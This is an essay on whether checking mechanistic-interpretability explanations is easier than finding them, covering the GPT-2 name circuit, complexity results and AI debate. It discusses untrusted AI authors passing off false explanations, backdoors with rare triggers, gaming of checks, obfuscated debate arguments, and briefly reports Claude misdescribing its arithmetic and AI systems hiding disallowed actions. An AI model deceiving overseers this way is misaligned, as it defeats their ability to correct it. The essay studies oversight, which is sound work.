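# Checking an explanation of a neural network versus finding one

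## What it means to find and to check an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network produces its behaviour. A neural network is a program that runs on a very large set of numbers adjusted by training. Nobody wrote down how it works, so researchers have to look inside to find out. They have to find an explanation and then check it. Finding one is slow, and many researchers would like to leave that to AI systems, or to outsiders they have no particular reason to trust, and do only the checking themselves. This plan works only if checking is easier than finding and catches wrong explanations.

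### Inside a network

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. For each input, the network does a series of multiplications and additions, layer by layer, and computes a new list of numbers, called an activation, at each internal point. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

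Much of the research concerns attention heads. At each token, a head computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, then copies information from the heavily weighted tokens to the current position. Researchers say the head "attends" to those tokens. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) sit between the attention layers and transform the information at each position without moving it to another.

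A behaviour is a regularity in the network's output, such as completing a certain kind of sentence with the right name. A mechanism is the chain of internal steps that produces the behaviour, and an explanation is a claim about which mechanism produces a stated behaviour. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require an explanation to be a causal, step-by-step account of real parts of the network that a test could show to be false. They add that matching the network's outputs is not enough, because an account can get every output right and still be wrong about the steps in between.

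Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the rough size of the sum, another computes the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When someone asks Claude how it did the sum, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method also gives 95, but it is a false account of what happened inside Claude.

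### The Mary and John circuit

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" as the next word. Wang, Variengien and colleagues set out to explain why in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They generated similar sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured how much higher the right name's logit was than the wrong name's. Over 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

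The behaviour must be stated exactly, because an explanation of why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John" does not by itself explain why it writes "Mary". The right name got only 49% of the probability on average, since other words can also follow "gave a drink to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) scored the same model on whether it produced the expected word, which it did about 80% of the time.

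Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that they say carries out the behaviour. It contains 26 of the 144 attention heads, and they summarise its work as a short algorithm: find the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

In the example sentence, three duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend back to the first "John" and register that the name has occurred before, and where. A parallel route does this less directly: two previous token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went", and four induction heads at the second "John" retrieve it from there. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move the result to the end of the prompt, where it shifts the attention of three name mover heads away from "John". The name mover heads attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output.

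The remaining ten heads fit the algorithm less well. Eight backup name movers mostly take over only when an experimenter switches off the regular name movers. Two negative name movers make the right name less likely, and Wang and colleagues can only speculate that this hedging limits the penalty when the model is wrong.

Parts of the account are very specific. The S-inhibition heads carry one signal for the position of the first "John" and another for the name itself, and the gap between the two logits is close to 2.31*p* + 0.99*t*. The variable *p* is 1 when the position signal is the original one and −1 when an experimenter has reversed it; *t* is defined the same way for the name signal, but is 0 for an unrelated name. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the name signal. Other parts of the account are missing. Wang and colleagues left out the MLPs, although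 the model cannot do the task without them, and they write that they do not understand the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads. The explanation is also local, meaning that it covers a listed set of inputs (here, sentences from the templates), whereas a global explanation would hold for every possible input.

Even this much took five researchers, who did not have time for some of the checks they wanted. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, note that such analyses have typically needed substantial time and several people. Researchers look at activations, guess which parts matter, intervene (change an internal value and watch the output), revise the guess and repeat. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) says this manual approach is labour-intensive, depends on subjective choices and does not scale to the thousands of connections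 in even a moderately sized model. Anthropic reported in 2025 that, even with newer tools, a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words, and that the tools captured only a fraction of the computation. An explanation of one model also does not fully apply to the next. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that drove its output did not attend to the two names.

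Researchers dispute how far the field has come since. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most single neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, answered that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The two claims are more compatible than they sound, because knowing what a neuron responds to leaves much of the mechanism behind a behaviour unexplained.

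### What "easier to check" can mean

People who say checking is easier than finding may mean that it takes less computation. *MechRL* (2026) describes the usual procedure for finding a circuit: choose a behaviour and a way to measure it, represent the network as a graph of parts and connections, then remove parts, testing after each removal that the behaviour survives. This requires searching over tens of thousands of connections. Checking that a finished circuit is sufficient can take as little as running it once on its own to see whether it reproduces the network's output. There are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 heads out of 144, but someone checking a proposed set of 26 can ignore the other combinations. How much computation this saves depends on the check. Wang and colleagues also wanted their circuit to keep behaving like the full network whichever of its 26 heads they switched off,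 but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so they could test only a sample.

Checking an explanation may also take less human skill and time than finding one, whether or not it takes less computation. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small model, a "previous token head". Haklay and colleagues tested that head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. A beginner could make that measurement, but deciding whether 42% is enough to justify the label takes an expert, and two experts may well disagree.

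The last meaning is that the check requires less trust in the author. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish believing a claim because of its content from believing it because its source has usually been right. They are discussing the predictions of AI models, but the distinction applies equally to explanations. A check reduces the need for trust if its verdict would be the same whoever had written the explanation. A reader doesn't need to trust the author of a proof that a computer has verified, even if verification took a month, but needs a great deal of trust to accept a fluent two-page summary after reading it for five minutes. When an overseer deals with an untrusted author (a human or AI who may be mistaken or may want a false explanation accepted), reducing the need for trust matters most, and the computation and skill required determine whether the overseer can carry out the check.

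### Wrong explanations that pass

A false rejection occurs when a correct explanation fails the check, and a false acceptance occurs when an explanation passes despite being wrong or leaving out something important.

A false rejection wastes work and leaves the overseer without an explanation until the author returns with a better case. A check that rejected everything would be useless. But a false acceptance does more damage, because the overseer believes they know how the model reaches some decision, puts the model into use and stops investigating, while whatever the explanation left out is still in the model.

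Researchers can accept a false explanation even when no one is trying to deceive them. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and the standard statistical methods of the day identified regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that their own field has the same problem, because several of its common methods yield plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Explanations of trained networks can also mislead. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) recall in *Evaluating Explanations* that two teams analysed the same model on the same task and arrived at explanations that both looked valid but contradict each other, so at least one is wrong.

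### The oversight problem

The people responsible for powerful models have increasing reason to want explanations of them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes on behalf of Anthropic's team that newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words, so reading their output may reveal less than it used to. AI systems have also tried to cover up actions that their developers disallowed. Yet Lindsey also says the team has moved away from its goal of fully understanding a network's mechanisms, towards work that can help safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. So two of the groups best placed to write a complete explanation by hand are not about to do so.

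An AI might write the explanation. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that designs its own experiments and describes what the parts of a circuit do, and Cammarata wants AI agents to test explanations in bulk. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that even fully automating the current methods would not produce satisfactory explanations. Even with better methods, the overseer still could not write the explanation, and the only author that could might be the same kind of system as the one under suspicion, perhaps even a copy of it. Claude's incorrect account of how it adds numbers is a mild version of this problem. In a more serious version, the AI writing the explanation has found a mechanism that it wants to keep hidden. A check should be able to withstand this even if no present model does it.

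Any check must first be able to distinguish correct explanations from incorrect ones when the author is honest and makes only ordinary mistakes. A check fails this requirement if an explanation of a random network can pass it.

A check may not work as well when the author selects explanations for passing it. A check that passes one wrong explanation in a hundred is respectable if the author submits a single explanation in good faith. But an author who privately tries a hundred different wrong explanations, each with an independent 1% chance of passing, will find at least one that passes about 63% of the time, and needs to submit only that one.

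An explanation can miss what a model does on rare inputs, as happened with the Mary and John circuit. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary to the prompt, so that her name also occurred twice, GPT-2 small rated the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, and some heads in the circuit attended to a position that the explanation does not cover. The researchers found these inputs because they knew how the circuit works and could guess where it would fail. But someone who plants a backdoor, a change that makes a model behave differently only on rare inputs, can choose a trigger that nobody would guess. A check that uses only ordinary sentences could then pass an explanation that omits the backdoor.

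## The general argument that checking is easier than finding

Someone could find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 by dividing 8,051 by each prime in turn. The first 22 primes leave a remainder, and the 23rd, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. Someone who already has the answer only needs to multiply 83 by 97. The difference in work grows quickly with the length of the number. If a 600-digit number is the product of two 300-digit primes, there are more than 10²⁹⁷ primes to try, while long multiplication of the two factors takes about 90,000 multiplications of single digits.

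Factoring methods faster than trial division exist, but RSA, a common encryption method, relies on even these being too slow for numbers of about this size. According to Tangermann's *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (2026), no AI company had publicly announced a way to break RSA as of 3 December 2026. But AI companies have told the US government about discoveries that affect the security of some cryptographic systems in use, Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026).

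### The class NP

A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One such question is "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 85?", and its certificate is 83. Boston University's *CS332* (2026), a course on the theory of computation, lists factoring among many problems that may be hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check.

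Another example, from Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do almost instantly.

The definition of NP requires short certificates only for "yes" answers. No one knows of a short certificate for the claim that no such group of 300 exists. Claims about neural networks can differ in the same way. Anyone can check the claim that a certain input sets off a backdoor by running the model on that input, but someone who claims that no input does so has no comparable evidence to offer. Some questions about circuits appear to lie outside NP.

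P is the class of problems that a computer can solve, and not just check, in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that most computer scientists believe some problems in NP are not in P, which would make those problems far harder to solve than to check. Nobody has proved this conjecture, P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in it at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long the hardest problems in NP must take to solve, and raised it by a point when the two companies proved an algebraic conjecture related to P ≠ NP.

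Within a day of the refutation, Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*, used the same method to prove that a computer can factor a number *N* without randomness in fewer steps than any fixed positive power of *N*, once *N* is large enough. The best earlier bound was roughly the fifth root of *N*. The new bound can still be far larger than any power of the number of digits, so it does not put factoring in P, but it shows that the gap between finding factors and checking them is smaller than anyone had proved before. Fortnow, who also believes P ≠ NP, notes that even if this were proved, programs could still solve the cases people care about perfectly well.

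### Wentworth's objection

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that arguments from P ≠ NP rely on a selected set of problems. A problem is in NP only if its solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP supports only the much weaker claim that checking is easier than finding among problems where checking is easy.

Checking can be harder than finding. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running, since a program that prints a single word and stops will do. But no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

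One commenter compared this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A worker can easily deliver a 12-inch pile. If the worker delivers one of 6.0000001 inches, the customer would need very precise instruments to check that it is tall enough, but can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, someone who asked for a program that halts and received one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic can send it back.

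The customer could even make this a rule and accept only programs with no loops and no instructions to run themselves again. Every such program halts, and checking for loops is easy. Or the customer could ask the author for evidence. Computer Things' *The Halting Problem is a terrible example of NP-Harder* (2025) gives a certificate for halting: the author states how many steps the program takes, and the checker runs it for that many steps. (The halting problem is still not in NP, because the number of steps can be enormous compared with the length of the program.)

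Wentworth's example compares writing one easy program with judging whatever program one is given, without its author's help. The same comparison applies to semiprimes, which are products of two primes. Anyone can make one by multiplying 83 by 97. Someone who sees only the product, 8,051, has to search for its factors to confirm that it is a semiprime, but doesn't need to search if the author also provides 83 and 97.

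An overseer could treat explanations of neural networks this way, and reject any that come without evidence the overseer can follow. This policy is good but only works if some acceptable explanation exists. A customer who wants any program that halts can ask for a simpler one, but an overseer wants an explanation of one particular model. If that model's mechanism has thousands of interacting parts and no short certificate, the overseer will reject even the correct explanation.

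The policy also depends on the overseer knowing which explanations they cannot judge. Wentworth's side of the discussion stressed that an adversary will look for a candidate that fools the checker, who then sees no reason to send it back. A programmer made the same point about code review, saying that a confused reviewer can ask for a simpler version, but the dangerous bugs are in code the reviewer wrongly thinks they understand.

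### How reliable a check has to be

The commenter with the sand pile thought that most people's belief that checking is easy comes from everyday experience, not from NP. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. The reply was that reviewing is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. If missing one carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The commenter answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that delegating work only requires a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

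Whether a meaningful chance of detection is enough depends on what happens when the check fails. A company can survive some fraud, and the risk of getting caught deters many employees from trying. An overseer who accepts one false explanation may deploy a model with a backdoor, and it is much less clear what would deter the explanation's author.

The discussion then turned to whether a third party could help. It is hard to tell whether a program has a security flaw, but usually easy to confirm a specific flaw once someone points it out. AI systems could point out such flaws. The commenter had looked at results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look.

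Wentworth's side countered that people would not notice tricks they could not recognise, so not having seen any proves little. The commenter replied that researchers can measure this by looking for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm. If someone still doubts that a flaw is real, an attacker can prove it by using the flaw to break into the software.

The commenter has the stronger argument, at least for flaws that somebody finds. But another participant asked what happens next. An AI reports a flaw, the programmers fix it, and the AI reports another, but nobody ever learns that no flaws are left. If the AI stops reporting flaws, the programmers can trust the software only by trusting the AI, because they have no proof to check that the flaws are gone.

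### Wentworth and Christiano

Wentworth thinks most of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, comes from their different views on how easy it is to check solutions. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to check and therefore expects people to succeed in delegating alignment research to AI.

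Wentworth bases his view partly on household products. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, water bottle or refrigerator, he would usually find a flaw that makes his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to remove. He didn't know to look for the flaw when he bought the object, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix it. He also mentions a long argument about single-hose portable air conditioners, which blow indoor air out of the window and so draw warm air into the house. He expects delegated alignment research to turn out bad in similarly non-obvious ways, because the people delegating it don't fully understand what they want or know what to pay attention to.

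Checking the work of someone you hire can be harder than checking something you buy. One example from the discussion is a contractor who delivers a large piece of code. In principle the customer could use software that proves the code correct, but stating exactly what "correct" means may be as much work as writing the code. Another example is an expensive one-off product that 100 people build and that fails at launch. The person who made one of the connectors may never find out whether that connector caused the failure, because finding the faulty part would be a large project.

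In a third example, Wentworth's side presented choosing the refrigerator that is best by one's own long-term values as a problem outside NP. A commenter pointed out that this is not a computational problem until someone specifies what "best" means, so no amount of computation would solve it. Similarly, more computation won't help an overseer check whether an explanation of a neural network covers "everything important" if the overseer hasn't decided what is important.

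Several people replied that Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano, who they said claims that checking a piece of work is usually easier than producing work of the same quality, not that checking is easy. A refrigerator with hidden flaws is evidence against this only if the buyer could build a better refrigerator with less effort than it takes to find the flaws. To show that Christiano does not think checking is easy, one defender added that he considers hiring difficult because it is hard to tell whether someone is good at their job.

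Wentworth answered that a single property nobody can check can be enough to make delegation unsafe. If a system is safe only when it is not deceiving anyone, and nobody can check for deception, then checking everything else does not make it safe to delegate the work.

The comparative claim seems right about refrigerators and most other purchases, and it is a good reason to delegate when the alternative is doing the work oneself. But the overseer of a powerful model may be unable to write the explanation at all. In that case, checking being easier helps only if the overseer can check reliably. The defenders may well be right about what Christiano believes, but such an overseer still needs the stronger claim that Wentworth attributed to Christiano.

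### Whether people can check research

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, claimed that evaluating is generally easier than doing, and that this holds for academic research, including alignment research. He pointed out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and that people can choose a smartphone they could never build. He accepted that there are exceptions, especially in cryptography, where encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption.

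Leike expected people to need help with this, so he wanted AI assistants to point out possible flaws, which people would then confirm or dismiss. His team had tried this with summaries. People found more flaws when they could read critiques by a language model. This was true of summaries written by an AI, by a human, and by a human who had deliberately included a subtle flaw. Leike described the effect as still fairly subtle. If such help works well enough, people could accept alignment research when it has no flaw that they would recognise if an assistant pointed it out. He added that it is hard to know when to trust the assistant.

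He also argued that it would be strange if judging alignment research were as hard as producing it, because anyone with a good idea would then struggle to convince others, and everyone would have to come up with the idea independently.

This is a reasonable argument about research by humans, but people who can check each other's research well enough may not be able to check an AI's well enough. Researchers do not judge a colleague's work on its content alone, because they usually also have grounds to think that the colleague was trying to get things right, as the philosopher Carlsmith notes in an essay on automating alignment research. He distinguishes evaluating an output, such as a paper, from evaluating the process that produced it. When the author is an AI, people may have much less evidence about the process, so they have to evaluate the output correspondingly better.

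Leike himself raised the main objection. An AI that gains from approval has an incentive to produce proposals that look good but contain a flaw nobody will find. Critics have illustrated this with made-up numbers. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible texts would look like promising alignment proposals to a reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct. A system that picked at random among the promising texts would choose a correct one about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Even if five years of expert study narrowed the promising texts to 2¹⁵⁰, nearly all of them would still be wrong.

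The defenders replied that the same count applies to human authors, yet it is not true that nearly everything they write is persuasive nonsense. They are right that the count is very little help in predicting what an author who is trying to be correct will write, since such an author does not pick at random from everything that would persuade a reviewer. The calculation describes only a search for approval. One defender also thought that when reviewers take a long time and have help from well-informed critics, doing good work soon becomes easier than fooling them. Nobody in the exchange had evidence about how much time reviewers would need.

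### Which research can be tested

Carlsmith thinks that whether checking is easier than finding depends on the kind of research. Some research aims to improve a number, such as a measure of how well a model predicts text, and anyone can see whether the number improved. Most work in physics or biology is harder to judge, because people have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. Still, scientists have a good record of reaching agreement, which Carlsmith credits to experiments and formal methods such as mathematical proof.

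Carlsmith calls the remaining work conceptual research. It includes philosophy, predictions about the distant future, and much of alignment research, such as overall safety strategies and ideas that nobody can test yet. People think and argue about these claims but never see the answer. He thinks humans have a fairly weak record of judging such work, since disagreements last much longer than in the sciences. He worries most about handing this kind of research to AI. He hopes AI systems will first do a great deal of testable alignment research, some of which will produce better ways to judge the rest.

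Explanations of neural networks seem testable at first. Carlsmith observes that neuroscience progresses slowly partly because researchers have limited access to the brain. But researchers with a copy of a neural network can read every number in it, change any of them and run it again as often as they like. So when someone proposes an explanation of what a particular attention head does, other people can test its predictions.

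But some of the judgement is conceptual. Measurement alone did not settle whether the "previous token head" deserved its name. Experimenters also have to decide whether a circuit that reproduces a behaviour on a few thousand sentences explains it, and what they may leave out. An author who wants a false explanation accepted might report every measurement correctly and mislead the overseer only about what the measurements show.

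### Mistakes and selected errors

Much of this dispute depends on where the wrong candidates come from. People who think checking is easy tend to have in mind a colleague's paper or an ordinary bug, where the mistake could be anywhere, including places where a reader will notice it. Wentworth's examples mostly involve candidates that had already been through some kind of selection. A manufacturer fixes the flaws that put customers off, so the flaws left in its products are mostly ones that customers overlook, even if nobody at the company planned this.

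Suppose again that a check passes one wrong explanation in a hundred, and that it passes every correct one. If half of an author's explanations are right, about 99% of those that pass will be right. Now suppose the network is so hard to understand that only one attempt in a thousand is right, and the author submits attempts until one passes. Only about 9% of the explanations that pass will be right, even though the author is honest and the check hasn't changed.

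The harder an explanation is to find, the more reliable the check has to be, even if whoever proposes it is honest. This is a problem for the plan to leave the search to AI, because people would most like to delegate the explanations that are hardest to find. Training can make the problem worse, because developers who reward an AI whenever its explanations pass a check are selecting for whatever passes. The AI may then learn to exploit the check's weaknesses without planning to.

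Multiplying 83 by 97 gives 8,051 no matter how many wrong pairs of factors the author tried first or what the author's motives were. A check that tests a sample of inputs, or relies on a reader's impression, can be affected by both, so its success at catching honest mistakes is a poor guide to how often a false explanation from an untrusted author will pass.

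## What complexity theory proves about finding and checking

Running a proposed circuit on an input shows whether it reproduces the network's output, whoever proposed it. But each run tests only one input, and an explanation may make a claim about a great many. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyzes how hard it is to find several kinds of circuit and shows that the difficulty depends heavily on the number of inputs.

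They studied multi-layer perceptrons on their own, without attention heads. Such a network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 if it is not. Write M for the network and M(x) for its output on input x. A circuit C is a subset of the neurons with the connections between them, and |C| is the number of neurons in it. The sufficient-circuit problem has a local and a global version:

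- Local: given M, one input x and a size limit u, find a circuit C with |C| ≤ u and C(x) = M(x).
- Global: given M and u, find a circuit C with |C| ≤ u and C(x) = M(x) for every possible x.

Without the size limit both would be trivial, because the whole network reproduces its own output.

### One input or every input

The local problem is NP-complete, which means that it belongs to NP and that a fast method for solving it would also solve every other problem in NP quickly. Adolfi and colleagues prove this by turning the search for a group of mutual friends into a search for a circuit. Their network has one input neuron, a neuron for each person, a neuron for each friendship, and one output neuron. A friendship neuron becomes active only if the circuit includes the neurons of both friends, and the output neuron gives 1 only if enough friendship neurons are active. For a group of 300 people,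 the output neuron needs 44,850 active friendship neurons, one for each pair in the group. A circuit of at most 45,152 neurons can therefore reproduce the output only if 300 people are all friends with each other. The network has four layers, so even shallow networks can be hard to search.

Checking a local circuit is easy, because a computer only has to count its neurons and run it once.

The global problem has the form "there exists a circuit C such that, for all inputs x, C(x) = M(x)". Questions of this form, in which a computer can quickly test any one circuit on any one input, make up a class called Σ₂ᵖ. The global problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so it is as hard as anything in that class. Here checking is hard too, because the checker must establish that the finished circuit matches M on every input. A single input on which they differ proves the circuit wrong, but no one knows how to give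 a short proof of correctness for every correct circuit.

Correct circuits probably don't all have short certificates. If they did, an author could submit each circuit with its certificate, and the global problem would be in NP. NP would then equal Σ₂ᵖ, which few complexity theorists expect. So there are probably networks for which requiring easily checked evidence would mean rejecting every correct explanation.

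Suppose a network takes 30 bits as input and has 100 neurons, each of which could be in or out of the circuit. There are 2¹⁰⁰ candidate circuits, or about 10³⁰. Checking one of them on a single input takes one run. Checking it on every input takes 2³⁰ runs, or about a billion. A computer that does a million runs a second would finish in 18 minutes. With 60 bits, the same computer would need more than 36,000 years. GPT-2 small, a language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, has around 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts.

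Researchers therefore test circuits on a list of inputs, as Wang and colleagues did with their sentences about Mary and John. Adolfi and colleagues think the difference between the local and global problems partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on a test set but not elsewhere. That seems plausible, although a simpler part of the explanation is that researchers did not test the circuits on other inputs.

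Simas (2026) measured such a gap in *Less Is Harder Than More*, though for a model's inputs rather than its internal parts. The model was a decision tree that recognises handwritten digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to recover all of the model's decisions on 510 test images, but 15 were needed for all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas found two images that differ in that block, match on the original 11, and get different predictions.

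Simas compared the leaves of the tree instead of running all 4.3 billion images. This was enough because each leaf, where a decision ends, covers a whole range of images. In general, checking whether even one input is unnecessary is about as hard as checking a global circuit, but a known structure can make the check manageable. An author could supply that structure, though the overseer would then have to confirm that it is correct.

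### Removing parts and settling for less

Wang and colleagues had too many subsets of heads to test them all. Adolfi and colleagues study a similar problem, which they call circuit robustness. Given an input x and a set H of neurons, the problem is to decide whether M(x) stays the same no matter which *k* or fewer neurons in H are removed. The local version is coNP-complete. Problems in coNP have short certificates for "no" answers, rather than for "yes" answers as in NP. Here the certificate is a group of at most *k* neurons whose removal changes the output. To confirm a "yes", the only general method known is, in effect, to try all the groups. The time this takes grows exponentially with the size of H but not with the size of the network, so an overseer could fully test a set of 10 neurons (1,024 subsets) inside a very large model.

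Adolfi and colleagues show that finding the smallest sufficient circuit remains hard even under looser requirements. Under standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a circuit only a few neurons larger than the smallest one, get closer to the smallest the longer it runs, or find the smallest with high probability.

A computer can quickly find a "quasi-minimal" circuit for a given input, which is a circuit C that reproduces M(x) and contains at least one known neuron *v* whose removal makes C fail. Suppose the neurons are put in any order and removed one after another. The full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing a single neuron must make the circuit fail. The computer can locate such a neuron by testing the midpoint of the sequence, then the midpoint of whichever half still goes from success to failure, and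 so on. For 100 neurons, this takes about seven tests.

The other neurons in the circuit may do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automated method of removing parts one at a time finds circuits of roughly this kind, which would explain both its successes and its inconsistent results. A circuit that reproduces one output and breaks when the author removes a chosen neuron should not impress an overseer, because anyone can produce one in seconds without understanding the network.

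Finding neurons that respond strongly to one list of inputs and weakly to another is also easy.

### How far these results reach

These are worst-case results. If the conjectures hold, no fast method works on every network, but one could still work on most networks that people train. The network that encodes a search for 300 friends was not produced by training. Real networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, for example because many circuits do the same job, though researchers would then have several rival explanations. Adolfi and colleagues doubt that circuits are so easy to find in real networks, because existing methods often disagree with each other or find circuits that don't reproduce the behaviour.

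The proofs also cover only multi-layer perceptrons, with single neurons as the parts. Language models contain such perceptrons, so the results are relevant to searches for circuits of those neurons, but not directly to searches for circuits of attention heads. The proofs require C(x) to equal M(x) exactly, but researchers who study language models usually accept a close match. Adolfi and colleagues leave open how much a looser standard would help.

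Even NP-complete problems can be manageable in practice. The local problem can be translated into Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true, and software for solving SAT has improved over decades. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues provable guarantees for automatically discovered circuits. The global problem cannot be translated efficiently into SAT unless NP and Σ₂ᵖ are the same.

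### Questioning the author

So far the author has only handed over a circuit, perhaps with a certificate. A checker who can also ask questions can settle much more. Suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to them, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. A friend who sees two colours will always answer correctly, but if the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess, and has less than one chance in a million of getting 20 answers in a row right.

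This is an interactive proof. The checker can learn something from an untrusted person that the checker could not have found out alone, because that person cannot predict the checker's questions. Computer scientists have proved that interactive proofs can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, coNP and Σ₂ᵖ. So an overseer who has a network's weights could, in principle, question an untrusted author and become almost certain that a circuit matches the network on every input.

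The author would have to do the work instead. In the standard proofs, even an honest author has to do about as much computation as running the network on every input, which is feasible for 30 binary inputs but hopeless for a language model. The method also works only for claims that are entirely about a program, and whether an explanation leaves out anything important is a matter of human judgement. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that applying the method to human judgement would require being able to read the "code" that a person's judgement runs on.

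*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue against each other while a human decides who wins. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The human doesn't need to think of these arguments, only to judge the last one. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of arguments and counterarguments, but a debate follows only one path through it.

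Each added statement lets the judge settle harder questions. A judge alone can answer questions in P. With one statement from a single debater, the judge can answer questions in NP, and with two opposing statements, questions in Σ₂ᵖ. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can answer any question in PSPACE. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the number of queries the judge must make to the debate grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

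A debate over the global circuit problem takes two statements. Alice names a circuit, Bob names an input on which he claims it fails, and the judge runs the circuit and the network on that input. If Bob always finds a failing input when there is one, the judge can tell whether the circuit works on a billion inputs by checking only one. But Bob has to find that input, and these results assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

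Irving and colleagues based their hopes for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that only experiments could show where it holds. In their own small experiment, two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could choose pixels but not fake them, so we can infer little from the result about debates in which a debater can make things up.

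### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Christiano, whose views on checking Wentworth had disputed, helped identify the most serious problem with debate. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates about physics questions in which one person had to defend a wrong answer. This debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. To do this, the debater picks a subclaim that would support the answer and that has about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats this many times. This yields enough false but plausible subclaims to defend the wrong answer, and the debater may not know which subclaims are false.

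Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which, because nobody has found the factors. If the judge picks a half and the dishonest debater splits it again, the honest debater is no better off.

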